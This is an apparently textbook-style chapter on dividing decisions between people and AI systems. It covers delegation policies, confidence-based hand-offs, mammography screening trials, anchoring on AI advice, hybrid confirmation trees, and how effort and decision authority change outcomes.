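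Handing over only some cases changes which AI is best. For example, an AI might book flights using market data without being told the purpose of the trip, which the traveller knows. The right price limit is $200 for a personal trip and $600 for a business trip, and the two are equally common. An AI built to minimise its average squared error would set the limit at $400 and be $200 out every time, so a traveller who is typically $100 out would never use it. An AI that always set the limit at $200 would be $400 out on business trips, but the traveller would book those and hand over the personal ones, which the AI would get exactly right.

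Greenwood and colleagues show that the best AI for delegation can outperform the best standalone AI as a teammate by an arbitrarily large margin. Designing one is hard because people decide when to use the AI based on what it is good at, so changing its strengths also changes which cases it needs to handle well. Repeatedly redesigning the AI around how people actually use it improves it, but this process can stop before reaching the best design.

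### Measuring where to draw the line

To decide which cases the AI should settle, a designer has to know how well people would do on the rest, including how they would react to what the AI tells them. In the August 2026 version of *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal and colleagues show that, under one main assumption, a single curve contains everything the designer needs to know about the people.

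Their task is to classify statements as true or false. The AI gives each statement a probability x of being true, and the probabilities are calibrated, so that 70% of the statements it rates at 70% are in fact true. An AI that settles a statement itself is right with probability max(x, 1 − x). The curve V(x) is the share of statements that people classify correctly when they see x and then decide. The method has four steps:

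1. Show people the AI's probability on a sample of cases and record how often they are right at each value. This gives V(x).
2. Let the AI settle the case wherever V(x) is below max(x, 1 − x).
3. For the other cases, check whether the curve is convex, meaning that it bends upwards like a bowl. If it is, show people the exact probability. Reporting both 40% and 60% as "50%" would give an accuracy of V(0.5), which on a convex curve can't exceed the average of V(0.4) and V(0.6).
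4. Weight the results by how often the AI gives each probability. This predicts the accuracy of the whole arrangement, or of any alternative, before anyone tries it.

The curve already includes the effects of distrust, overconfidence and reduced effort, so the designer doesn't have to model them separately. The main assumption is that people's accuracy depends on the AI's message only through the probability it conveys. People shown "70%" must be equally accurate whether the AI rated all those statements at 70% or rated half at 50% and half at 90%.

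People who weighed the AI's probability perfectly would never do worse than max(x, 1 − x), because they could simply follow it. Step 2 therefore assigns cases to the AI only if people use its advice badly.

In the first stage of the experiment, in July 2024, 1,501 online participants each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia. They could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct classification. The AI was GPT-4o without web access. With its help, participants were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the AI alone (73.3%).

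The averages were similar, but there were large differences depending on the AI's probability for each statement. When that probability was 50%, participants were right 62% of the time, while the AI could only have guessed. When it was below 33% or above 69%, participants would have done better by following the AI. The best policy was therefore for the AI to decide those statements itself and to show people its probability for the rest.

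A second stage, with new participants, tested this policy and four others.

| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI settles confident cases, people see its probability on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| AI settles confident cases, people decide the rest unaided | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| People decide everything and see one of three AI signals | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
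| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything unaided | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 seconds |

The best policy was 1.6 percentage points more accurate than the AI alone. It was 2.6 points more accurate than having people decide every case with the AI's probability in view, and it used less than half of their time. Nearly all of the gain came from using the AI's confidence to decide who should get each case. Showing people the AI's probability on the hard cases added only 0.2 points, which could be chance. A small effect makes sense, because the AI's probability is least informative on those cases.

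The predictions were further off for unaided people than for the other policies. A likely reason is that statements that are easy for the AI are also slightly easier for people, which the curve can't capture.

Participants fell short mainly because they trusted their own information too much. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their neglect of the AI would have added only 0.1. An earlier study found the opposite pattern in radiologists, who gave the AI's information too little weight but were not overconfident in their own. A boundary measured on one group of people may therefore be wrong for another.

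A designer can also use the method to predict the effect of replacing the AI without running a new experiment. Agarwal and colleagues kept the same curve and substituted GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, with web access, which was right 86.4% of the time alone. The best policy would still hand 13.9% of statements to people, compared with 45.5% for GPT-4o, but the predicted gain over the AI alone falls from 2.3 points to 0.4. People would have to judge about 35 statements for each extra correct answer, up from about 20. If the cost of their time is included, the AI should probably decide some of those statements too.

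If people instead made every decision after seeing Sol's probability, accuracy would drop to 83.0%. This assumes they would treat Sol's "90%" exactly as they treated GPT-4o's, but they might defer more to an AI they knew was much better. The figures also understate how good Sol is, because in 12 of the 20 supposed errors that Agarwal and colleagues examined, the answer key was wrong or the statement was ambiguous.

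### Handing over part of a case

A layer can also keep a case and hand over only part of it. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) use submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, to work out which parts to send to people. An AI scores each paper on ten aspects, such as originality, clarity and the rigour of its evidence. A human reviewer then judges only a few of those aspects, and a statistical model predicts the paper's average review score from all ten AI scores and the reviewer's judgements.

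In the linear version of the model, the value of asking a human about one aspect is

(weight of the human's view in the final score)² × (variation in the human's view that the AI's scores don't predict)

If the AI marks every paper too generously for clarity by the same amount, the model can subtract the excess without human input, however large it is. But if the AI gives almost every paper the same mark for rigour while reviewers' opinions vary widely, it is worth asking a human about rigour, provided that rigour affects the final score.

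Across 3,408 submissions from 2019 and 2021, human views on three aspects predicted the average review score almost as well as human views on all ten. The average error was within 0.013 of a point, on a ten-point scale. Choosing aspects only by importance, or only by how much the AI and the reviewers disagreed, worked much less well. The same few aspects were best for every paper, so a conference could divide the work once instead of paper by paper.

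Tan and colleagues used a language model to extract views on each aspect from full reviews that people had already written, so no reviewer in the study judged only three aspects. A reviewer who must assess a paper's rigour may have to read most of the paper anyway, so asking about three aspects instead of ten might not save 70% of the effort. The prediction is also only a recommendation, and a person would still make the final decision on acceptance.

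Sometimes the question is about a whole collection of cases, such as whether enough of the programs written by a company's AI work. In *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing*, Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2026) propose a procedure called SCALE for answering such questions at the lowest cost. For each program, SCALE can pay for a cheap AI verdict, pay a human for the true answer, or get the AI's verdict first and then decide whether to pay the human as well. It stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

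Once the AI has given a verdict, a human's answer is worth only what it adds to that verdict, so SCALE sends people the cases where the AI's report leaves the most uncertainty worth resolving. SCALE can also skip the AI when a human will check the program whatever the AI reports, because paying for the AI's verdict would then waste money. Under the cost-ordering rule, the AI stops no cases here, so its cost per case stopped is infinite.

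In simulations, SCALE cost up to 36% less than using only people or only the AI, whichever was cheaper, and up to 39% less when the test had stricter error limits. It saved little when human review was very cheap or very expensive. The savings depend on the assumption that the human is always right, and escalation would be worth less if the human made mistakes.

### Breast-cancer screening

Many European screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, although only about 6 women in 1,000 turn out to have cancer. That leaves a lot of easy cases to hand over. Three large studies have tried this, each dividing authority differently between the AI and the radiologists.

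Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard double reading or screening with Transpara, an AI that scores each examination from 1 to 10. AuntMinnieEurope's *Swedish group investigates how AI can enhance breast screening* reported when the trial began that one radiologist would read examinations scored 1 to 9 and two would read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists decided whom to recall for further tests, but they were to recall the riskiest 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The AI's score determined how many radiologists read an examination, but the AI couldn't clear anyone by itself.

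*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the control group. Radiologists made 44% fewer readings (61,248 instead of 109,692), according to ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*.

Finding more cancers isn't necessarily a benefit, since some would never have harmed the patient. The trial's final results therefore count *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with the AI and 1.76 without. This is good evidence that the AI did not raise the rate much, but the difference is too small to show that the AI lowered it. Screening with the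 AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women, so the AI didn't add false alarms.

Germany's PRAIM study varied the order of AI and radiologist according to how suspicious the examination was. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, describe a system that tags the least suspicious examinations as "normal" before the radiologist opens them. For the most suspicious ones, it shows an alert, which they call a safety net, only after the radiologist has called the examination clear.

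Radiologists in PRAIM still read every examination and could reject both kinds of advice. If either of the two readers was suspicious, a conference of radiologists decided whether to recall the woman. Among 461,818 women, the adjusted cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with the AI and 5.7 without, and the AI group had a slightly lower recall rate. Radiologists accepted 1,077 safety-net alerts, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

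The radiologists' checks on the "normal" examinations achieved much less. They recalled 1,905 women whose examinations the AI had tagged as normal and found 20 cancers, which is about 94 false alarms per cancer. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if the "normal" tag had been final, radiologists would have had 57% less to read and recalls would have been 15% below the control group's, while detection would have stayed almost as high. However, PRAIM wasn't randomised. Radiologists chose when to use the AI, and some used it mainly for examinations it had already tagged as normal, so the results depend on a statistical correction for that habit.

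The AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, tested such a hand-off by assessing 31,301 women with two methods in parallel (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026, *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*). One was standard double reading. In the other, the AI system Transpara cleared every examination that scored 1 to 7 with no human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with its support.

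| Study | Examinations the AI settled | Cancers found per 1,000, without and with AI | Recalls per 1,000, without and with AI | Change in readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | None | 5.0, 6.4 | 20, 22 | −44% |
| PRAIM, as run | None | 5.7, 6.7 | 38.3, 37.4 | None |
| PRAIM, if "normal" were final | 57% | 5.7, 6.7 | 38.3, 32.6 | −57% |
| AITIC | 64% | 6.3, 7.3 | 48, 55 | −64% |

(The MASAI recall figures come from an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women.)

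The AITIC trial did not show that the AI method kept the rise in recalls within the limit set in advance. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that the share of women with a false alarm rose from 4.2% to 4.8%. Examinations cleared by the AI never lead to a recall, so the extra recalls must have come from the 36% that radiologists read with the AI's support. The radiologists may have followed the AI's marks too readily, or recalled more women because they knew that the low-risk examinations had been removed. A programme could therefore have the AI hand over the harder cases without showing radiologists its marks, although it might lose some of the additional cancers found.

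Of the 252 cancers that the two methods found between them, the AI method missed 24 and standard reading missed 54. ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, instead compares 11 missed cancers with 54 in *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026). Those 11 were in examinations that the AI had cleared. Radiologists using the AI missed another 13 in examinations it had passed on to them, so 24 is the fairer number to compare with 54.

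A selective hand-off can't correct those 11 confident errors, about one in every 1,800 examinations the AI cleared. In the trial, standard reading caught them, so the AI never had final authority over a patient's care, but in routine use it would. ScreenPoint Medical notes that neither Transpara's American clearance nor its European certification covers reading without a radiologist.

The true number of confident errors is probably higher, because a cancer that both methods missed would be found only later. It could also differ from place to place. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies up to 2025, found that the AI had an average chance of 0.89 of rating a random cancer as more suspicious than a random healthy examination, but the plausible range for a new setting was 0.73 to 0.96. The review concludes that the evidence didn't yet support replacing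 radiologists, though the review was too early to include AITIC. A cutoff of 7 that was tolerable in Córdoba could miss many more cancers elsewhere, so a programme would need radiologists to read a large sample of its own low-scoring examinations before letting the AI clear them.

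## How seeing the AI's answer first changes human judgement

Radiologists in the Spanish screening trial may have recalled more women because they followed the AI's marks. Psychologists call this influence *anchoring*. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the tendency to rely too much on the first piece of information we receive and to treat the final judgement as an adjustment to it. A loan officer who first sees the AI's "refuse" may then read the accounts looking for reasons to refuse.

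Anchoring on an AI can lead to *overreliance*, which means accepting its answer when it is wrong. The opposite mistake is *underreliance*, rejecting its answer when it is right. If a person makes a yes-or-no decision after an AI, these are familiar quantities under new names. The overreliance rate is 1 − c, where c is the person's correction rate, and the underreliance rate is the new-error rate, e. (Some researchers count only the cases in which the person first disagreed with the AI, since nobody needs to rely on an AI to reach an answer they already had.)

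An officer who anchors on the AI's verdict corrects fewer of its mistakes but also overturns fewer of its correct decisions, so c and e both fall. An officer who writes down a verdict before seeing the AI's may anchor on their own instead, which raises both rates. The same officer therefore has a different c and e in each arrangement, and only an experiment can show which pair of rates is better.

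### Radiologists who rarely changed their minds

The experiment by Fogliato and colleagues is useful because its participants, veterinary radiologists, were experts doing their normal work. Eleven saw the AI's estimates from the start, and eight made their own judgements before seeing them. The AI gave a confidence level for each possible finding and showed a red flag when that level was 60% or above.

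The flag had more influence on the radiologists who saw it from the start. They reported 20% of the findings just below the cutoff and 48% of those just above it. For the radiologists who judged first, the figures were 25% and 40%. The AI's confidence was almost the same on both sides of the cutoff, so most of the increase in each group probably came from the flag itself. When the AI flagged a finding that needed urgent care, the two groups reported it about equally often (67% and 65%), but for less critical findings the rates were 76% and 65%.

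The radiologists who judged first changed only 70 of their 10,560 provisional answers after seeing the AI's. That was about 5% of the answers that disagreed with the AI. Their final diagnoses were therefore almost the same as their unaided ones, even though the AI was more accurate than they were.

Overall accuracy was 91% for those who saw the AI's answer first, 90% for those who judged first, and 94% for the AI alone. Accuracy is a poor measure of skill here because only 7% of the findings were present, so someone who answered "absent" every time would have scored 93%. A comparison limited to findings on which radiologists seldom disagree is more informative, because the answer key is most reliable for those findings.

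| | Sees the AI's answer first | Judges first |
|---|---|---|
| Right when the AI is wrong (c) | 62% | 66% |
| Wrong when the AI is right (e) | 4% | 6% |

Both rates are lower when the AI's answer comes first, as we would expect from anchoring. The layer quality, c/e, is about 16 for the radiologists who saw the AI's answer first and 11 for those who judged first. With so few radiologists, though, these differences could easily be due to chance.

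If the rates were exact, having experts judge first would prevent 4 errors in every 100 cases the AI got wrong and add 2 in every 100 it got right. It would reduce errors overall only if the AI were wrong more than a third of the time. An AI that inaccurate would rarely be in use, so protecting experts from anchoring could easily cause more errors than it prevents.

### Newer experiments disagree about the order

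Agudo and colleagues showed 150 people in Spain three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that pointed towards guilt or innocence. A fictitious AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating matched the witness statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. Half the participants judged each case before seeing the AI's rating, and the others judged afterwards.

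In the third case, where the AI's rating was wrong, 37% of those who had seen it judged correctly, compared with 66% of those who had not yet seen it. Seeing the AI's ratings helped by about as much as it had hurt when the AI was right. In the first two cases, 63% of those who had seen its ratings got both right, compared with 35% of those who hadn't.

Judging first protected people only briefly. Once the first group saw the wrong rating and had to confirm or change it, only 43% ended with the right verdict, compared with 34% of the group that saw the AI's rating at the start. That difference could be chance. Few people in either group fully accepted the wrong rating. Of the 150 participants, 25 endorsed it and 67 settled on "medium", which counted as an error. The AI's mistake seems to have made people doubt what the witnesses said more than it convinced them of the opposite.

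*Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) found that judging first can even increase overreliance. In the study, 298 online participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, with help from a simulated AI that was right in 11 of 15 cases. Participants who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's prediction had about 1.6 times the odds of accepting a wrong prediction, compared with those who did not. Their initial answers were right 67% of the time. Final accuracy across the whole experiment was 73%, the same as if participants had always accepted the AI's prediction.

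Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already worked through a case were more open to advice about it. Their result depends on only four wrong predictions, which every participant saw. Participants also earned the same pay however well they did, but careless participants would probably have stuck to their first answers, which would have produced the opposite result.

*Designing AI-Based Work Processes* (2025) reports an experiment in which physicians made the best diagnoses when they saw the AI's advice after making their own first diagnosis, and the worst when they had no advice. Those who judged first processed the clinical information more thoroughly and were better at telling right advice from wrong. The experiment does not settle the question, because the physicians had to think aloud as they worked, which may have made them engage with the advice more than they would on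 a busy ward.

By contrast, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) found some evidence in favour of showing the AI's answer first. Seventy American doctors worked through written cases with a version of GPT-4 that compared its diagnoses with theirs and commented on the differences. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% on average, and those who analysed the case first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and the next steps for the patient, which matter most in practice. The AI alone averaged 87%.

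In that trial the AI also anchored on the doctors. When the doctor went first, the software received the doctor's answers along with the case, with instructions to ignore them and analyse the case independently. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues found that the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of the cases where the doctor had gone first, and in 3% of those where the AI had. An AI that repeats the doctor's ideas gives a poor second opinion, so this may partly explain the disadvantage of having the AI go second. Designers can avoid this more easily than human anchoring, by having the AI analyse the case before it receives the doctor's answers.

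Fogliato's radiologists abandoned about 5% of the answers that conflicted with the AI's, while Spillner's participants abandoned 35%. Confidence may explain part of the gap. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's. Each extra point of confidence, on a five-point scale, lowered the odds of switching to the AI's answer by about 42%, after controlling for whether either answer was right. The result is tentative because the study had only 27 participants, but it fits the idea that experts who commit to an answer tend to keep it.

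Whether judging first helps therefore depends on how it changes people's response to the AI's advice. It helps if it makes them better at recognising wrong advice, as it did for the physicians who thought aloud. If it only makes them less willing to follow any advice, it helps when the AI is less accurate than they are and hurts when the AI is more accurate.

A system can also withhold its recommendation and show only the evidence. Le and colleagues asked people to judge whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price. Some saw the AI's answer and the evidence for it, while others saw only the evidence for and against each of the three prices. The second group made more accurate decisions and accepted fewer wrong answers, though underreliance increased slightly. Without a recommendation, people have no single answer to anchor on, but they may still be swayed by how the AI weighs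 the evidence.

### Asking a second person instead

In the hybrid confirmation tree, a second person settles disagreements between the first person and the AI. This avoids the problem of order because neither person sees the AI's answer.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared this arrangement with ordinary AI advice in 10 existing datasets. Together, the datasets contained about 41,800 judgements by 1,229 people on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. For each case, they paired people who had judged it without AI and worked out what the tree would have decided. They then compared the tree's accuracy with that of people who had received the AI's advice.

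The tree was more accurate in all 10 datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.3. In six of the datasets, the same people judged cases with and without advice. In the other four, one group judged with advice and another without it, so Berger and colleagues had to infer how often advice changed someone's mind.

If people are right with probability p_H, the AI is right with probability p_AI, and all errors are independent, the accuracy of the tree is

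p_H·p_AI + p_H·(1 − p_AI)·p_H + (1 − p_H)·p_AI·p_H

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. In the second, the AI is wrong and the tiebreaker sides with the first person. In the third, the first person is wrong and the tiebreaker sides with the AI.

Suppose officers are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%. The three terms are then 56%, 9.8% and 16.8%, so the tree is right in 82.6% of cases and needs a second officer in 38%.

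The formula for an advised officer has the same first term but replaces the tiebreaker with the officer's own reaction to the advice:

p_H·p_AI + p_H·(1 − p_AI)·(1 − f) + (1 − p_H)·p_AI·h

Here h is the chance that an officer who disagrees with the AI adopts its answer when the AI is right, and f is the same chance when the AI is wrong. Berger and colleagues estimated that h was 34% and f was 20% across the datasets. At those rates, the advised officer is right in 75.4% of cases, below the AI's 80%.

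### Why tiebreakers side with the AI more often

When the AI was right and the first person disagreed, tiebreakers gave the AI's answer 71% of the time, about twice as often as advised people adopted it. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, tiebreakers rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for advised people.

The tiebreakers were new people who judged the same case without seeing the AI's answer, so this doesn't mean they trusted the AI more. When the AI is right, someone who disagrees with it has made a mistake and has to recognise it in order to change their answer. A second person hasn't made that mistake and will often get the case right. But if the AI is wrong, the person who disagrees is already right and only has to keep their answer, while a second person might make the same error as the AI.

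The tree does better overall because the AI was right in most of the disagreements. The table combines the rates above with how often each kind of disagreement occurred.

| First person and AI disagree | Share of all cases | Right with an advised person | Right with a tiebreaker | Right if the AI always prevails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is right | 21% | 34% | 71% | 100% |
| AI is wrong | 13% | 80% | 47% | 0% |
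| Right decisions gained, out of all cases | | 17.5% | 21.0% | 21% |

On this rough calculation, the tree gains 3.5 points over advice, somewhat less than the pooled estimate of 4.45. A rule that always follows the AI would gain at least as much. These are averages, and in some datasets the tree did beat the AI alone. But a bank that is free to let the AI decide should compare the tree with that option as well as with advice.

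The formula gives a higher accuracy because it assumes that errors are independent. If they were, tiebreakers would be right equally often whether the AI was right or wrong. They were right 71% of the time when the AI was right and 47% when it was wrong, which suggests that many of the same cases are hard for both people and AI systems. Using the measured rates in the loan example lowers the tree's accuracy from 82.6% to 79.6%, just below that of the AI alone.

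### Independence or an extra person?

The tree differs from ordinary advice by hiding the AI's answer and bringing in a second person when there is a disagreement. None of the datasets included advised people who could also consult a second person, so the comparison can't directly separate the effects of these two differences.

The formulas give some idea of what such an arrangement might achieve. Suppose h and f have the values above, and each officer makes a judgement, sees the AI's answer and then decides. If the first officer still disagrees with the AI, a second officer goes through the same steps and makes the final decision. The table keeps the assumptions that officers are right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent.

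| Arrangement | Right decisions | Officers needed per case |
|---|---|---|
| One officer, no advice | 70.0% | 1 |
| One officer with advice | 75.4% | 1 |
| Majority of three officers, no AI | 78.4% | 2.42 |
| AI alone | 80.0% | 0 |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | 82.6% | 1.38 |
| Two officers with advice, the second only if needed | 83.1% | 1.27 |

(The majority vote calls a third officer only when the first two disagree.)

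In this model the extra person accounts for the whole gain. Two advised officers do slightly better than the tree and need less time, because some first officers accept the AI's answer and no longer need a tiebreaker. In practice the tree might do better, since two people who see the same persuasive wrong answer could both accept it. The advantage of hiding the answer therefore depends on how much more often people make the same mistakes when they see it, which can't be measured by studying only one advised person.

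Berger and colleagues' results by skill level also suggest that the second person matters a great deal. They grouped people into low, middle and high performers by their accuracy without AI, and compared the tree with giving advice to the first person.

| First person | Low-performing tiebreaker | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low performer | −1.0 | +9.3 | +17.0 |
| Middle performer | −3.3 | +3.3 | +9.7 |
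| High performer | −2.9 | +2.1 | +5.6 |

(Figures are percentage points of accuracy gained or lost.)

Independent judgements are not enough on their own. The judgements were independent in all nine pairings, but the tree did no better than advice when the tiebreaker was a low performer. A bank that adopted the tree should use its best officers as tiebreakers, which is feasible because they would see only the disputed files.

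If the AI is more accurate than the officer, the bank can, without a second person, record the officer's independent verdict alongside the AI's and follow the AI whenever they differ. In the example, the decision is then right 80% of the time, compared with 75.4% when the officer sees the AI's answer before deciding. But under this rule the officer's verdict has no effect, so the bank might as well not ask for it.

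### Where the tree struggles

Using a second person takes extra time. Berger and colleagues report that people and the AI disagreed in 22% to 49% of cases, although their table gives 20% for expert endoscopists. If they disagreed in about a third of cases and the gain was 4.45 points, a bank would need roughly seven extra judgements for each additional right decision. At $50 a file, each additional right decision would cost about $370, which is cheap if a wrong loan decision costs thousands but expensive for sorting beer reviews.

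The tree also does badly when people are close to guessing. In the hotel review dataset, participants without help could tell fake reviews from real ones only 51% of the time, while the AI was right 87% of the time. By the formula, the tree would be right in 69% of cases, because nearly half of all cases would go to a tiebreaker who was also close to guessing.

On the hotel reviews, the tree was more accurate than the basic form of advice, because people ignored too much of the advice. But it was less accurate than three of the versions that gave people extra information along with the AI's answer. The largest gap was 6 points, against a version that showed people the AI's accuracy. This may have persuaded them to follow the AI more often, as they should have. Across all 16 versions of advice with explanations or similar information, the tree was more accurate than 11, about as accurate as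 two and less accurate than the three above.

The tiebreakers in these datasets also didn't know they were breaking a tie. An officer who receives only disputed files knows that a colleague and the AI disagree, and may take more care or assume that every file is a close call. The first officer might also take less care, knowing that the AI's verdict provides a check. Pairing old judgements can't capture either reaction, so the estimate of 4.45 points still needs to be tested with people who actually work this way.

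### Can the pair beat its better half?

Beating AI advice is a lower standard than complementarity, which requires the human and the AI together to outperform the better of the two alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, pooled 106 experiments on this question. Berger and colleagues, in their earlier paper on the tree, summarise it as finding that combinations often did worse than the better partner. They tended to outperform people working alone, which helps to explain why advice can seem successful to an organisation that never tests the AI by itself.

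The experiments since then mostly fit this pattern. The doctors in Everett's trial did no better than the AI alone, Spillner's participants only equalled it, and the veterinary radiologists fell short of it. When an AI is much better than its users, they can add little to its answers but still have many chances to overrule it wrongly.

The tree's formula shows how good people must be for it to beat the AI. The tree overrules the AI only when two people independently disagree with it, so it comes out ahead if

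p_AI/(1 − p_AI) < [p_H/(1 − p_H)]²

People can improve on an AI only if its odds of being right are lower than the square of a person's odds. If each person is right 70% of the time, they can improve on an AI that is right up to 84% of the time. The limit is 69% for people who are right 60% of the time and almost 99% for people who are right 90% of the time. Skilled people can therefore help even a much better AI, but only if their errors are independent of one another's and of the AI's.

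That condition is hard to meet. In their earlier paper, Berger and colleagues applied the tree to six datasets, including skin cancer diagnoses and geopolitical forecasts. The tree beat a majority vote of three people by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgements, but it was less accurate than the AI alone in all six. In five of the six, people's decisions were more similar to each other's than to the AI's. When two people agreed against the AI, they had often made the same mistake, so their agreement was weaker evidence than the formula assumes.

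Complementarity is easier to achieve when people decide only the cases that suit them, as in the earlier fact-checking experiment. But seeing the AI's answer can also spoil their judgement on those cases. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions that a system had passed to people because the AI had low confidence. The AI had got 76 of them wrong. Showing people the AI's two most likely answers made them much more accurate on the questions it had got right, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy on the others, where they adopted its wrong answers more than half the time.

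People did not show the same pattern when they answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the AI's answers. A bank that sends its hard cases to an officer might therefore do better not to show the officer the AI's verdict, although withholding the AI's answers made little difference to accuracy in the fact-checking experiment.

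## Effort, incentives and responsibility at each position

How hard a loan officer works affects how many errors they correct and how many they add. Reading the accounts a second time takes effort, and the effort seems less worthwhile if an AI will catch any mistakes or has already done most of the work. Moving the officer to another place in the chain can therefore change their correction rate and new-error rate, even if they see the same information in both places.

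### Why effort pays more at the end

*Optimal Integration*, whose ordering rule puts the higher-quality layer later, works out how much effort people make in each position. People in early layers make relatively little effort and use it mainly to correct errors, while those in later layers work harder and concentrate on avoiding new errors.

One possible reason comes from the algebra for two layers. In the bank example, the AI corrects 60% of the wrong decisions it receives and spoils 10% of the right ones. If the officer goes first and corrects one more wrong decision, the AI would have had a 60% chance of correcting it anyway, and now has a 10% chance of spoiling it. The officer's extra work therefore reduces the expected number of final errors by only 1 − 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.3. If the officer goes last, the same correction reduces it by 1.

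The table shows how far the final error rate falls when the officer improves by one percentage point.

| Improvement | Officer first | Officer last |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects 1 point more of the wrong decisions | 0.15 points | 0.25 points |
| Spoils 1 point fewer of the right decisions | 0.15 points | 0.75 points |

Both improvements are worth more at the end, where no one reviews the officer's work. Avoiding new errors gains the most value, because the AI has already cut the share of wrong decisions from 50% to 25%, which leaves more right decisions that the officer could change to wrong ones.

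A very good AI weakens this incentive. If it leaves 2% of decisions wrong, raising the officer's correction rate by one percentage point improves overall accuracy by only 0.02 points, and the officer can avoid new errors with no effort by passing on whatever the AI decided.

Effort can also make a bad order look like a good one. Suppose the officer spoils 4% of right decisions when going last, but 8% when going first because the AI will check them. The officer's quality is 0.4/0.08 = 5 when measured in the first position, which is below the AI's 6, so the ordering rule would keep the officer first. It is 0.4/0.04 = 10 when measured in the last position, so the rule would keep the officer last. The bank's records would support whichever order it already used, even though 20.2% of decisions end up wrong with the officer first and only 18.0% with the officer last.

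### Authority as a reason to try

If effort depends on position, an organisation may want to give someone the final say just to keep them working. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) studies this choice with a model that the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole developed for employers and employees.

In the loan example, each application has one set of terms that is best for the bank and another that the officer likes best, perhaps because it pleases the client. Other terms could be so bad for both the bank and the officer that refusing the loan is better than choosing blindly. The AI identifies the bank's best terms with probability E, without effort. The officer works out the value of every option with probability e, and a higher e takes more effort. Whoever has final authority chooses after hearing what the other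 has found.

The bank's best terms give it a profit of B and give the officer βb. The officer's favourite terms give the officer b and the bank αB. Both α and β are at most 1, and they measure how closely the two sides' interests agree. The officer's gain from working out the options is

- (1 − Eβ)b if the officer has final authority, because an officer who learns nothing can still accept the AI's terms;
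- (1 − E)b if the AI has final authority, because what the officer learns then matters only when the AI has failed.

So the officer tries at least as hard with authority as without it. A better AI reduces the officer's effort in both cases, an effect Athey and colleagues compare to falling asleep at the wheel.

To see what this costs the bank, suppose α is 0.9, β is 0.5, the officer would succeed 80% of the time without an AI, and the cost of effort rises with the square of e. The last two columns give the bank's average profit as a percentage of B.

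| AI finds the best terms | Officer succeeds, with authority | Officer succeeds, without it | Profit if the officer decides | Profit if the AI decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 80% | – | 72.0 | – |
| 20% | 72% | 64% | 70.4 | 66.1 |
| 50% | 60% | 40% | 74.0 | 68.0 |
| 80% | 48% | 16% | 84.8 | 82.9 |
| 90% | 44% | 8% | 90.0 | 90.7 |

The officer should have final authority until the AI succeeds more than 87.5% of the time. A weak AI is worse than none, even if it is free and never misleads, because it leads the officer to put in less effort, and this loses more than the AI adds. To be worth having, the AI must succeed more than 40% of the time if the officer is in charge, and more than 61% if the AI is.

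In this example the bank should use either the best AI available or none. It would choose a weaker one only if effort dropped more suddenly. Suppose instead that the officer either studies a file fully or not at all. Studying reduces the officer's payoff by 40 and succeeds 80% of the time, and the officer gains 100 from their own favourite terms and 50 from the bank's. If the AI has final authority, the officer studies only if the AI succeeds at most half the time. An AI at that limit earns the bank 86% of B. An AI that succeeds 60% of the time earns it only 60% of B, because the officer has stopped reading files.

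The bank could instead keep the 60% AI and give the officer final authority, which would earn 84%. Weakening the AI to 50% is narrowly the best of these choices. Athey and colleagues call the weakened version an "unreliable AI".

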